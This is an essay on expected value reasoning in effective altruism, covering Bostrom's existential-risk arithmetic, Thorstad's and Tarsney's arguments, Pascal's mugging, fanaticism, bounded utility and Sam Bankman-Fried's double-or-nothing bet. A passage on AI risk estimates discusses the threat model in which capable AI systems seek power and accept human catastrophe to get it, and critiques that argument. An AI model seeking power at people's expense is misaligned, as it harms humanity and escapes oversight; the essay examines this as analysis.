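# Expected value reasoning in effective altruism and AI risk, and the objections to it

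## The expected value rule and the case for preventing extinction

The **expected value** (EV) of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Expected value maximization is the rule that, when outcomes are uncertain, one should choose the option with the highest EV. The rule is important in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Many of them compare charities, careers and causes in this way. Some conclude that reducing the risk of human extinction, especially extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI), should take priority over almost any other cause. Some critics reject the rule, while others accept it but dispute the numbers.

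### Expected value and expected utility

For an option whose possible outcomes have values v₁, v₂, … vₙ and probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose a donor can save one life for certain, or pay for a project that has a 1% chance of saving 200 people and otherwise saves nobody. If each life counts as one unit of value, the certain rescue has an expected value of 1 and the project has an expected value of 0.01 × 200 = 2. Under the rule, the donor should pay for the project, even though it will almost certainly fail. A donor who follows the rule is *risk-neutral*, meaning indifferent between a sure amount of value and any gamble with the same expected value.

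Decision theorists more commonly defend the weaker rule of maximizing expected *utility*. This rule also weights outcomes by their probability, but it adds up their utilities, which may rise more slowly than their values. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2026) gives the example of a utility function equal to the square root of the number of lives saved. For a donor with that function, the certain rescue has an expected utility of 1 and the project has 0.01 × √200, or about 0.14, so the donor saves the one person. A donor whose utility rises more slowly than value in this way is *risk-averse*. The usual axioms of rational choice require only that some utility function fit a person's preferences. A person can therefore satisfy all of them and still refuse to maximize expected value, so risk neutrality needs a separate argument.

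Effective altruists usually begin that argument from the equal worth of lives. The two-hundredth person saved has as much to lose as the first, whereas the two-hundredth dollar matters less to its owner than the first one did. This settles how value grows with the number of people saved, but not whether to gamble with their lives. Expected value is also practical, because it puts malaria nets, vaccine research and asteroid defence on a single scale. Another argument is that luck averages out over many gambles. Donors who funded 1,000 independent projects like the one above would save 2,000 people on average, with only about a 3% chance of saving fewer than the 1,000 they could have saved for certain. However, averaging helps little with extinction, because humanity cannot take that gamble a thousand times.

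### Bostrom's argument

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known expected value case for reducing such risks in a 2003 paper, which also discussed the cost of delaying technology, and a 2013 paper. In the later paper, he claimed that reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million human lives.

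David Thorstad, a critic of the argument, sets out the scenario behind Bostrom's claim in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). In this scenario, humanity never leaves Earth, and a population of one billion survives for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁸. Multiplying 10¹⁶ by 10⁻⁸ gives 10⁸, or 100 million lives, so Bostrom's arithmetic is correct.

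Bostrom regarded this scenario as conservative. If people settle the stars, his estimate rises to at least 10³² lives, and to 10⁵² if simulated minds count. He then assumed the largest figure had a 1% chance of being right and considered cutting risk by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point. He valued that cut at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. The factors he states multiply to 10³⁰, so he understated his result by a factor of ten billion. The discrepancy doesn't change his conclusion, because the stakes are so large either way.

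The argument relies on value adding up from person to person. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, illustrate this with ten billion people who each have a welfare of 1. One could either raise all of them to 2 or create any number of new people with a welfare of 1.5. A total utilitarian, who adds up welfare, prefers creating the new people if there are enough of them. An average utilitarian prefers helping the existing people, however many new ones could be created, because helping raises the average to 2, while creating new people always leaves it below 1.5.

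Tarsney and Thomas show that the disagreement shrinks if there is a large enough "background population" of beings whom the choice does not affect, such as all the animals that have ever lived. When that population is very large, each newcomer shifts the average by nearly the same small amount, so average utilitarians count newcomers much as people who simply add up welfare do. They conclude that many people who reject simple addition should still give considerable weight to preventing extinction.

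### What a dollar buys

Bostrom's calculation does not include the cost of reducing the risk, but Tarsney adds one, using deliberately cautious figures. He assumes a 1% risk of human extinction by 2100, the median forecast of 89 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) in a tournament that the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues organized. The 80 subject experts in the same tournament gave a median of 6%. Tarsney also assumes that biotechnology accounts for a tenth of the 1% risk. He uses an estimate from a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie that spending $250 billion on biosecurity would reduce the biological risk by at least 1% of its level.

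The reduction in the probability of extinction is therefore 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. Dividing this by $250 billion gives a reduction of 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ per dollar. If ten billion people live in each century for the next billion years, 10¹⁷ lives are at stake, and each dollar saves about 4 of them in expectation. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the most cost-effective health programme it has found, which gives vitamin A supplements to children, saves a life for about $3,500. On these figures, $3,500 spent on biosecurity would save about 14,000 lives in expectation.

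However, the donor would almost certainly never save anyone, because the $3,500 buys only about one chance in seven trillion of preventing extinction. The estimate of what money can achieve is also uncertain. In 2017 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice to altruists, guessed that $100 billion could lower total extinction risk by one percentage point, or 10⁻¹³ per dollar, which is 2,500 times Tarsney's figure. Even on Tarsney's figure, though, biosecurity matches the health programme in expected value if humanity's survival is worth about seven trillion lives, far fewer than either philosopher assumes.

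### Applying the argument to AI

80,000 Hours, in *The case for reducing existential risks*, proposes that civilization's first priority should be to survive, because if it survives it can still try to solve every other problem. Whether AI should rank first among the threats depends on how likely it is to kill everyone and how much people can reduce that likelihood.

The largest survey of AI researchers on the subject dates from 2023 and was published in full in 2025. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) summarizes the 1,321 answers to its general question, which covered both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The figure for extinction alone is presumably lower. Kauk put the same question to 241 language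 models and got a median of 10%. He thinks the models' answers probably reflect published surveys of this kind, in which case their agreement adds little evidence.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a panel of experts in May and June 2026 about a disaster smaller than extinction, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, where rapid progress means that AI can match or surpass the best humans in cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Extinction should be less likely. In Karger's tournament, the median AI expert gave 12% for a catastrophe of that size and 3% for extinction from AI; the superforecasters gave 2.13% and 0.38%.

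Some people in the field give much higher estimates. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50%, with no stated date. People who think a danger is large are more likely to choose to work on it, so these numbers are a poor guide to opinion in the field at large. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger himself warned that nobody knows how to elicit good forecasts of improbable events.

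The reasoning behind the estimates is also disputed. Many high estimates rest on the claim that capable AI systems with very different goals would all seek power, because power is useful for nearly any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that the usefulness of power is not enough. Money is useful for most human goals too, yet few people rob banks. An argument for extinction or permanent disempowerment must show that AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about people, that they would accept catastrophe to get it. He finds that the leading arguments do not show this. He is right to distinguish power being useful from AI systems being willing to accept catastrophe for it, but part of his evidence is weaker. It consists of a language model's stated refusal to harm people for the sake of a cancer cure, and a model's answers may not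 match its actions.

These percentages measure the total risk, not the chance that a particular donation or career makes a difference. Suppose one researcher's career lowers a 5% risk by a millionth of its level (a figure chosen purely for illustration), to 4.999995%. The researcher then has a one in 20 million chance of averting the catastrophe. If 10¹⁷ lives are at stake, the career saves five billion lives in expectation, and that entire figure comes from an outcome that almost certainly won't happen.

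The calculation can also count only the roughly eight billion people alive now. The same career would then save 400 lives in expectation, as many as a gift of $1.4 million to the best health charities. The case for spending money depends very heavily on how much each dollar reduces the risk of extinction. At Todd's rate of 10⁻¹³ per dollar, saving a life costs $1,250, which is less than with vitamin A supplementation. At the rate Tarsney derives for biosecurity, it costs about $3 million, and nobody has a reliable figure for AI.

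Not every serious danger from AI involves extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports expert estimates for 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. The experts judged that 18 of them each have at least a 10% probability of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies carry on as at present. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a purely financial disaster would qualify. A government could act on these estimates without taking a view on the far future.

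### If the risk recurs every century

Thorstad's main objection concerns the 10¹⁷. In *High risk, low reward* he grants the expected value rule and the importance of future people, and asks what surviving this century actually gains. He begins with a simple model, due to the philosopher Toby Ord, in which each century of human life has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The chance of getting through i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, and the expected value of the future is

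V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

Ord puts existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six. If that risk recurs every century, humanity can expect about five more centuries after surviving this one, so V is 5v. That is compared with ten million centuries in the billion-year scenario.

Suppose an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth the present century plus the expected future, v + v(1 − r)/r, which simplifies to v/r. The gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on r. Removing this century's risk entirely is worth one extra century of human life, whether the risk was 20% or 0.2%. A higher risk means that removing a given fraction of it raises the chance of survival more, but it also makes survival worth less, because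 extinction is likely to come sooner afterwards. In this model the two effects cancel, so a high estimate of extinction risk is not in itself a reason to give the problem priority, though people often treat it as one.

This greatly changes Tarsney's calculation. His $250 billion removes 1% of a risk that makes up a tenth of all extinction risk, or a thousandth of the total. If a century contains ten billion lives, that is worth ten million lives, at $25,000 each. The best health charities save a life for a seventh of that. Thorstad gets a similar result by reworking Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figures. In their most favourable model, biosecurity costs between $0.125 and $5 per year of life saved. When he assumes a recurring 20% risk and counts benefits only in the present century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000, compared with roughly $100 for leading health programmes.

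He also argues that Bostrom's reduction of one millionth of a percentage point looks small only because Bostrom measures it against the total risk over the whole future, most of which nobody alive today can influence. Humanity would need an extinction risk below about two in a million in every century to have even that small a chance of lasting a billion years.

Thorstad tests whether more generous assumptions would support the argument. Suppose the risk is 20% per century and an action cuts this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries, the action is worth half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of that number, the action is worth four and a half times as much as the present century. If every century has the same value but the action cuts the risk by a tenth in all of them, it is worth only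 five-ninths of a century.

### The time of perils

The case for preventing extinction still holds under one assumption. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilization passes through a dangerous period between acquiring powerful technology and learning to handle it. If humanity is in such a "time of perils", and the risk later falls to a very low level and stays there, then surviving the present makes an immense future possible. The table gives Thorstad's values for cutting this century's risk by 10%, as multiples of the present century's value, assuming a risk of 20% a century until the perilous period ends.

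| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The argument requires the perilous period to be short and the safety that follows to be nearly complete. Thorstad doubts both. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they give few details of how this would reduce the risk many times over. Political unity would help, since a world government would have everyone's survival to consider. But India and China each already contain more than 15% of the world's population, so a world government would have less than seven times as many people to consider as either of their governments does. It would have about twenty-five times as many as the United States government, whose country contains about 4%, but this is still well short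 of what the argument requires. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more and more on safety. But the danger in that model comes from consumption, while the risks that worry people most, such as engineered pathogens and AI, come from new technology.

Thorstad does not address the possibility that AI itself would end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under a single authority able to manage every other risk. This is a serious omission for anyone whose main concern is AI, though nobody has shown that such an arrangement would be safe or would last.

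Tarsney's reply to Thorstad does not require the time of perils hypothesis to be likely. He thinks it would be overconfident to give it less than a one-in-a-thousand chance. Suppose survival has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to the full 10¹⁷ lives, and otherwise leads to very little. The expected number of lives is still 10¹⁴. If each dollar spent on biosecurity reduces extinction risk by 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, biosecurity saves a life for $250, which is again far less than the health charities need. The costs are equal only when the chance falls to about one in 14,000. Uncertainty about the size of the future also tends to raise the expected number of lives. For someone who thinks 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ lives are equally likely, the expected number is about 5 × 10¹⁷, which is five times the midpoint in orders of magnitude, 10¹⁷.

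The reply applies the expected value rule correctly, but it multiplies one small probability by another. The donor with $3,500 had one chance in seven trillion of preventing extinction. Given a one-in-a-thousand credence in lasting safety, the chance of preventing extinction and thereby securing the long future is one in seven quadrillion, and nearly all the value of the gift comes from that chance. Many people would accept that credence as reasonable. Tarsney points out that a credence of one in a billion billion would also be enough if the future in question is Bostrom's 10⁵² lives, because the product is 10³⁴ expected lives. A risk-neutral donor has no grounds for accepting the first calculation and rejecting the second, and so comes close to what philosophers call fanaticism, the thesis that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good.

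## Pascal's mugging and tiny chances of enormous value

A person who will accept any chance, however small, of a large enough prize can be exploited by anyone who promises one. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if he doesn't get it, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many 3s, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the number is so large that no ordinary degree of doubt makes the expected number of deaths small.

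Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) retells the story as a dialogue between a mugger and the mathematician Blaise Pascal, who had argued that a chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly cost. The mugger offers a magical reward for Pascal's wallet instead of making a threat, and Pascal hands it over. The mugger insists that his powers are finite, so the puzzle does not depend on infinite values. Suppose Pascal thinks there is one chance in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) that the mugger will deliver. A promise of 10¹⁶ happy days is then worth one day in expectation, and a promise of 10¹⁸ is worth a hundred. If Pascal hesitates, the mugger can promise more days.

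Larger promises are also harder to believe. If p(N) is the probability that the mugger will deliver N units of value, the offer is worth N × p(N), and raising N stops helping him only if p(N) falls at least proportionally. Yudkowsky points out that standard formal versions of Occam's razor do not make it fall that fast. They set a hypothesis's prior probability by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the probability. A short program can describe an enormous number. Even if 3↑↑↑↑3 took 1,000 extra bits to describe, the probability would fall by a factor of only about 10³⁰¹, which is negligible compared with 3↑↑↑↑3.

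One reply is that p(N) should fall in proportion to N, because very few people could ever decide the fate of N others. But if the probability is exactly 1/N, every such offer is worth one life in expectation, and saving a life for five dollars is 700 times cheaper than doing so through the best health charities. The probability would have to fall faster than 1/N, and such a steep drop would also stop people from believing good evidence that their actions affected a great many others. Another reply is that paying might be as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them. But the two probabilities would have to be almost equal for the effects to cancel, and nobody can distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ from one of 10⁻¹⁹.

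### The argument for fanaticism

Fanaticism is the thesis that for any finite good x and any probability p above zero, there is some finite good y such that a chance p of getting y is better than getting x for certain. Expected value maximization implies this if value has no upper limit, since y only has to be worth more than x/p. The thesis implies that some offer from a mugger would be enough, but not that any particular mugger has offered enough.

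Most people find it absurd to prefer a tiny chance of an enormous payoff to a modest but certain one, but there is a simple argument for doing so. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance of winning by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket that gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability below 10⁻²¹, and dies that night.

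The argument needs two premises. The first is that some slight drop in probability is always worth accepting for a big enough increase in the prize. The second is transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Together they imply that the last ticket is better than the first. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) accepts that kind of conclusion. *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism* describes a version in which the prizes are lives saved and each step multiplies the probability by 0.999999. It takes about 14 million steps to bring the chance down to one in a million. Anyone who wants to stop before then has to refuse a step that lowers the chance by one part in a million, however much it increases the prize.

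It is hard to refuse such gambles consistently. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and someone would not trade it for a 9.9% chance of saving more lives, no matter how many. Beckstead and Thomas change the raffle so that it saves 10,000 people in 99 of every 100 winning cases and 999 in the other. This is surely an improvement. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves no one, which is a gamble the person refused.

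Tarsney thinks a different argument for fanaticism is stronger, though he ultimately rejects it. The argument starts with a million groups of 1,000 possible people. One option guarantees that a single group, picked at random, will exist and live happily. The other has a one-in-a-million chance of creating all the groups, a billion people, and otherwise creates nobody. Each possible person has a one-in-a-million chance of existing under either option. If only individuals' prospects matter, the options are equally good, so the second option outweighs any good that the first outweighs. The same reasoning works for any number of groups.

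Tarsney replies that it is reasonable to care how the world as a whole turns out. He imagines that Earth is doomed and humanity can build only one of two escape ships. One works only if the universe is full of other civilizations, the other only if it is otherwise empty, and scientists think the two cases are equally likely. The choice doesn't change any individual's prospects. It still seems sensible to build the ship that works in the empty universe, because then intelligent life will survive somewhere in either case. If that preference is rational, so is preferring the certain 1,000 people.

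### The St. Petersburg game

The main argument against fanaticism comes from an eighteenth-century puzzle. In the St. Petersburg game, someone flips a fair coin until it lands tails. The prize is 2 if that happens on the first flip, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on, doubling each time. If the prizes are lives saved, the expected number is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite, although every possible result is finite. Someone who maximizes expected value therefore prefers playing the game to any result it could have.

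Everyone who accepts fanaticism has this problem, whether or not they use expected value. For any good x₀, fanaticism implies that there is a prize x₁ such that a half chance of it is better than x₀, a prize x₂ such that a quarter chance of it is better than x₁, and so on without end. A game that offers all these prizes, with those probabilities, is better than each of them.

Tarsney shows how this leads to a bad choice. In an example with illustrative numbers, a fanatic must choose between two games that depend on the same coin. The lower game saves 4, 8, 16, … lives, and the higher game saves exactly twice as many in every case. Anyone who picks the higher game will see its result and may then exchange it for a new St. Petersburg game, with a new coin, that saves 2, 4, 8, … lives. The fanatic knows she will make the exchange whatever the result, because she prefers the new game to saving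 any finite number of lives. Picking the higher game would therefore leave her with the new game, which is worse than the lower game, so she picks the lower game. If she had taken the higher game and kept its result, she would have saved twice as many people, however the coin fell.

The fanatic could try to commit herself in advance to keeping the result. Tarsney doubts that an earlier plan should override what she now rationally prefers. He thinks her best reply is to accept the loss and argue that infinite cases may defeat any rule. She could also deny that the prizes can grow forever, since the reachable universe may hold only so many lives. Strictly speaking, that gives up fanaticism by putting a limit on value. But a limit as high as Bostrom's 10⁵² lives is little help against a mugger.

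### Ignoring small probabilities

The simplest way to refuse the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* lists the choice of threshold as one of four main objections to this approach. If the threshold is one in 100,000, a chance slightly below it is ignored, however great the prize, while a chance slightly above it counts in full. A mugger who can raise his victim's credence just above the threshold therefore still succeeds.

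The rule also depends on how one divides up a risk. A company whose product has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone could list a thousand ways for it to happen, each with a one-in-a-million chance, and ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a better version, which ignores the best and worst results of each option, up to some threshold of total probability, except to break ties. Splitting a result into smaller pieces no longer matters, but the threshold is still arbitrary.

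The improved version also does little about existential risk. Lowering the chance of extinction from 5% to 4.999995% is a tiny change, but extinction is far too likely to fall within the 0.01% or so that the rule ignores at the bottom of the range. The rule therefore counts the change in full, as expected value does.

Rethink Priorities distinguishes low objective chances from low credences that reflect ignorance about the world. Rounding down only these credences would dismiss the mugger but still count the risk of asteroid impacts, whose frequency astronomers can estimate. Probabilities of AI catastrophe also mostly reflect ignorance, but they are not low enough to round down on any ordinary threshold.

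### Bounded utility

A bounded utility function has a ceiling that no outcome can exceed. One example, where n is the number of lives saved, is

u(n) = n / (n + 1,000,000,000)

Suppose saving one person has a utility of about 10⁻⁹, saving a billion has a utility of 0.5, and nothing reaches 1. If the victim thinks there is a 10⁻¹⁶ chance that the mugger will deliver, the offer's expected utility can't exceed 10⁻¹⁶. Giving the five dollars to a health charity that saves a life for $3,500 has an expected utility of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹², roughly 14,000 times that limit, so the victim should refuse however much the mugger promises.

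Near the ceiling, though, the function leads to strange choices. Saving 100 billion lives for certain has a utility of 0.9901, while a 99% chance of saving 10⁵² lives has an expected utility just under 0.99. The agent would therefore choose to save the 100 billion, giving up a 99% chance of saving vastly more lives to avoid a 1% risk of saving none. A higher ceiling or a slower approach to it would only move the problem to larger numbers.

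If an altruist cares about the whole world, as she presumably does, n should count good lives she cannot affect as well as those she saves. The table shows how likely the mugger's story would have to be before she should pay the five dollars, assuming he promises enough.

| Good lives she cannot affect | Credence at which she should pay |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 700 billion |
| 100 billion (10¹¹) | 1 in 71 trillion |
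| 100 trillion (10¹⁴) | 1 in 70 quadrillion |

The more lives there are elsewhere, the closer the world is to the ceiling, and the less one more life adds. The mugger's prize also loses value, but more slowly. Someone whose credence is one in ten quadrillion should refuse him in the first two worlds and pay him in the third. Whether she should pay therefore depends on how many happy people there are in other galaxies. Wilkinson counts this kind of dependence, including on events in ancient Egypt, among the drawbacks of rejecting fanaticism.

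Beckstead and Thomas also describe a case in which a bounded utility function, meant to stop people from chasing remote possibilities, can require them to chase one. The people of a utopia have good records of a long and happy history, but they cannot quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. They can choose an action that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true, or one that helps everyone alive if it is false. The first can have higher expected utility, because if the history is as good as it seems, the world is already so close to the upper bound on utility that helping everyone adds almost nothing.

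### Tarsney's middle position

Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that some objections to rejecting fanaticism apply only to implausible versions of that view, and that the other objections apply to fanaticism too. Tarsney is less optimistic about rejecting fanaticism completely. He proves that no consistent rule can always rank a sure improvement above a small enough shift in probability.

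Suppose an agent follows a rule of always preferring to make every possible outcome one step better over any shift of one-thousandth in probability, however much is at stake. She faces 1,000 equally likely outcomes and is offered a change that improves all of them by one step but also makes the first one 1,000 steps worse. She accepts, because the loss affects only a thousandth of the probability. She then accepts the same change with the loss falling on the second outcome, then the third, and so on to the last. Every outcome has now gained 1,000 steps and lost 1,000 steps, so she is back where she started, even though she preferred each change to leaving things as they were.

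Tarsney therefore defends a middle position, that rationality permits a range of attitudes. People may maximize a bounded utility function, or they may have no settled preference between some long shots and safe bets. The St. Petersburg game rules out being fanatical without limit, and the cycle rules out always refusing small shifts in probability. On this view, someone may refuse the mugger but may not ignore small effects on large risks as a general rule.

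This seemingly permissive position becomes much stricter if one must also avoid stochastically dominated options, as nearly all decision theorists agree one should. One option *stochastically dominates* another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. Tarsney (2019) shows in *Exceeding Expectations* that this rule is much more demanding for people who are uncertain how much value the rest of the world contains.

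Suppose a gamble is equally likely to save two lives or cause one death. Considered alone, it does not dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing gives a better chance of avoiding a loss. The result can change when we consider the total value of the world, which also depends on things the gamble doesn't affect. For any given total, winning the gamble brings the world up to it if the value of everything else falls short by up to two lives, and losing takes the world below it if everything else exceeds it by less than one life. When uncertainty about everything else is wide enough, and very high and very low values are not too improbable, the first range is nearly twice as likely as the second. The gamble then gives a better chance of reaching every total, so it dominates doing nothing.

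In one of Tarsney's examples, the agent is 95% sure that the value of the rest of the world lies within a range of 1,000 lives. A gamble has a 50% chance of losing one life and a smaller chance of saving two. It has positive expected value if the chance of saving them is above 25%, and it dominates doing nothing if that chance is above about 25.2%. If the gamble could save 2,000 lives instead of two, its expected value is positive above 0.025%, but dominance requires about 0.3%, which is twelve times as high. Dominance requires nearly the same probability as positive expected value for ordinary gambles, but a much higher one for long shots.

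Tarsney's 2026 book applies this to a donor with $3,500, who can save one life through a health charity or spend the money on reducing extinction risk. He puts the uncertainty about the rest of the world (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles) at 10¹⁴ human lives or more. Most of this comes from animals, because nobody knows how many have lived or whether their lives were good on balance. He assumes that the average vertebrate counts for at least a ten-thousandth as much as a human. Spending on extinction risk dominates if its chance of success exceeds the number of lives the charity would save divided by this gap. For one life, the threshold is 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 100 trillion.

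On the cautious biosecurity figures, spending $3,500 has a 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ chance of preventing extinction. Tarsney assumes only a 1% chance that humanity would then achieve most of its potential, which reduces the figure to 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, about a seventh of the 10⁻¹⁴ that dominance requires. Benjamin Todd's more optimistic guess gives 3.5 × 10⁻¹², which is 350 times the threshold. If Todd's guess has even a 1% chance of being right, the average is at least 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is still above the threshold. Tarsney concludes that reducing extinction risk very likely dominates, so even people who reject fanaticism should prefer it.

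That conclusion relies heavily on the animals. In the 2019 paper Tarsney used a gap of a billion lives, which he called conservative, and the threshold was about one in a billion. Neither estimate comes close to that. It is also odd for a donor's duty to depend on uncertainty about prehistoric fish, although Tarsney can reply that the dominance rule is far harder to give up than the intuition that such things are irrelevant. The result also doesn't solve Pascal's mugging. Five dollars buys only a seven-hundredth of a life, so by the same formula the threshold for paying the mugger is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷. Someone whose credence is lower than that may refuse to pay whatever he promises, but someone whose credence is 10⁻¹⁶ has to pay if the promise is big enough.

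### Is AI safety a Pascal's mugging?

Critics sometimes say that people who work on AI extinction risk have fallen for a Pascal's mugging. The usual reply is that the risk is not tiny, since the median researcher surveyed put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5%. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* says more generally that people misapply the term to cases where the stakes are high but the probability is not small.

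The critic can answer that one person's effect on the risk is tiny, even if the risk isn't, and that a decision should be judged by the difference it makes. This is correct, so an individual can't decide what to do from the size of the total risk alone.

The EA Forum entry compares work on AI risk to voting, where each voter also has very little chance of changing the result. The comparison is good because small contributions add up in both cases. A million more votes may well get a candidate elected, whereas the mugger's story is no more likely to be true if a million people give him five dollars each. Reducing AI risk resembles voting if the field as a whole can lower the risk noticeably, which is plausible but much less certain than the effect of a million votes.

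Tarsney's threshold gives a rough check on the individual case. Suppose someone could either work on AI safety or take a better-paid job and donate $1.4 million over a career, saving about 400 lives. With a gap of 10¹⁴ lives, and again a one-in-a-hundred chance of a great future after survival, AI safety dominates if the person has more than about one chance in 2.5 billion of averting the catastrophe. With a gap of only a billion lives, the chance would have to exceed one in 25,000, which few careers could offer.

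The charge is strongest against arguments that rest on a tiny credence in something like 10⁵² future lives. It is much weaker against someone who counts only people alive today, since a career with a one in 20 million chance of averting extinction would still match those donations in expected value. Whether the career offers that chance depends on AI and on what safety research can do, which no rule for handling tiny probabilities can tell us.

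## Sam Bankman-Fried's double-or-nothing bet and the criticism after FTX

Risk neutrality also causes trouble when the odds are close to even, if someone can take the same gamble repeatedly. Sam Bankman-Fried, a large donor to effective altruist causes, defended taking such gambles repeatedly while he ran FTX, then one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted him of defrauding its customers and investors of billions of dollars (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

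### The bet

In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022), recorded that January, Bankman-Fried told the economist Tyler Cowen that he felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen then asked whether he would play a double-or-nothing game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance of losing everything, and whether he would keep playing.

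Bankman-Fried first asked to assume that the two Earths would be in separate universes, because otherwise humanity might have settled the second planet anyway and a copy would not double the value. He also wondered how a player could know that the offer was genuine. He never explicitly said yes, but he set these doubts aside and defended continuing to play. When Cowen objected that repeated play would leave nothing, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence."

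If one Earth has a value of 1, a single round has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, more than the 1 the player stakes. After n rounds, the expected value is 1.02ⁿ and the chance that anything survives is 0.51ⁿ. After ten rounds, the expected value is 1.22 Earths, based on a 0.12% chance of having 1,024 Earths and a 99.88% chance of having none.

However many rounds a player plans, one more would raise the expected value, so there is no best point at which to stop. But a player who never stops is certain to lose eventually, and the expected value of that plan is zero. Someone who judges each round separately therefore ends up with the worst available result, even though each calculation is correct. This problem is closely related to the St. Petersburg game. A bounded utility function avoids it because another doubling eventually adds too little utility to justify the risk.

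The answer is easier to defend for a single round. The prize has to be worth as much as everything the player might lose, including humanity's whole future, and few people imagine a copy of the Earth as being that good. People already alive would gain nothing from the copy and would face a 49% chance of death, so anyone who counts only their interests should refuse. Someone who gives the new people equal weight and still refuses has to explain why the second Earth matters less than the first. Refusing on principle also has drawbacks, as Beckstead and Thomas showed with the devil's tickets.

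Bankman-Fried's caveat also matters more than it seems. Suppose both Earths are in the same universe and either could eventually settle all of it, so the second is useful only as a backup. If each has an independent one-in-six chance of failing, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97%, compared with 83% for a single Earth. Playing the game once gives a 51% chance of having two Earths, so the overall chance of success is about 50%. Since this is lower than 83%, a risk-neutral player should decline.

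### Welfare, money and other people's money

Discussions of Bankman-Fried often run together three claims:

- An altruist should be risk-neutral about welfare.
- An altruist should be risk-neutral about the money she plans to donate.
- An altruist may gamble with money that belongs to other people.

Cowen's game concerns only welfare. Someone who is risk-neutral about welfare is also risk-neutral about money only if each extra dollar does as much good as the last. Being risk-neutral about either doesn't entitle anyone to use customers' deposits.

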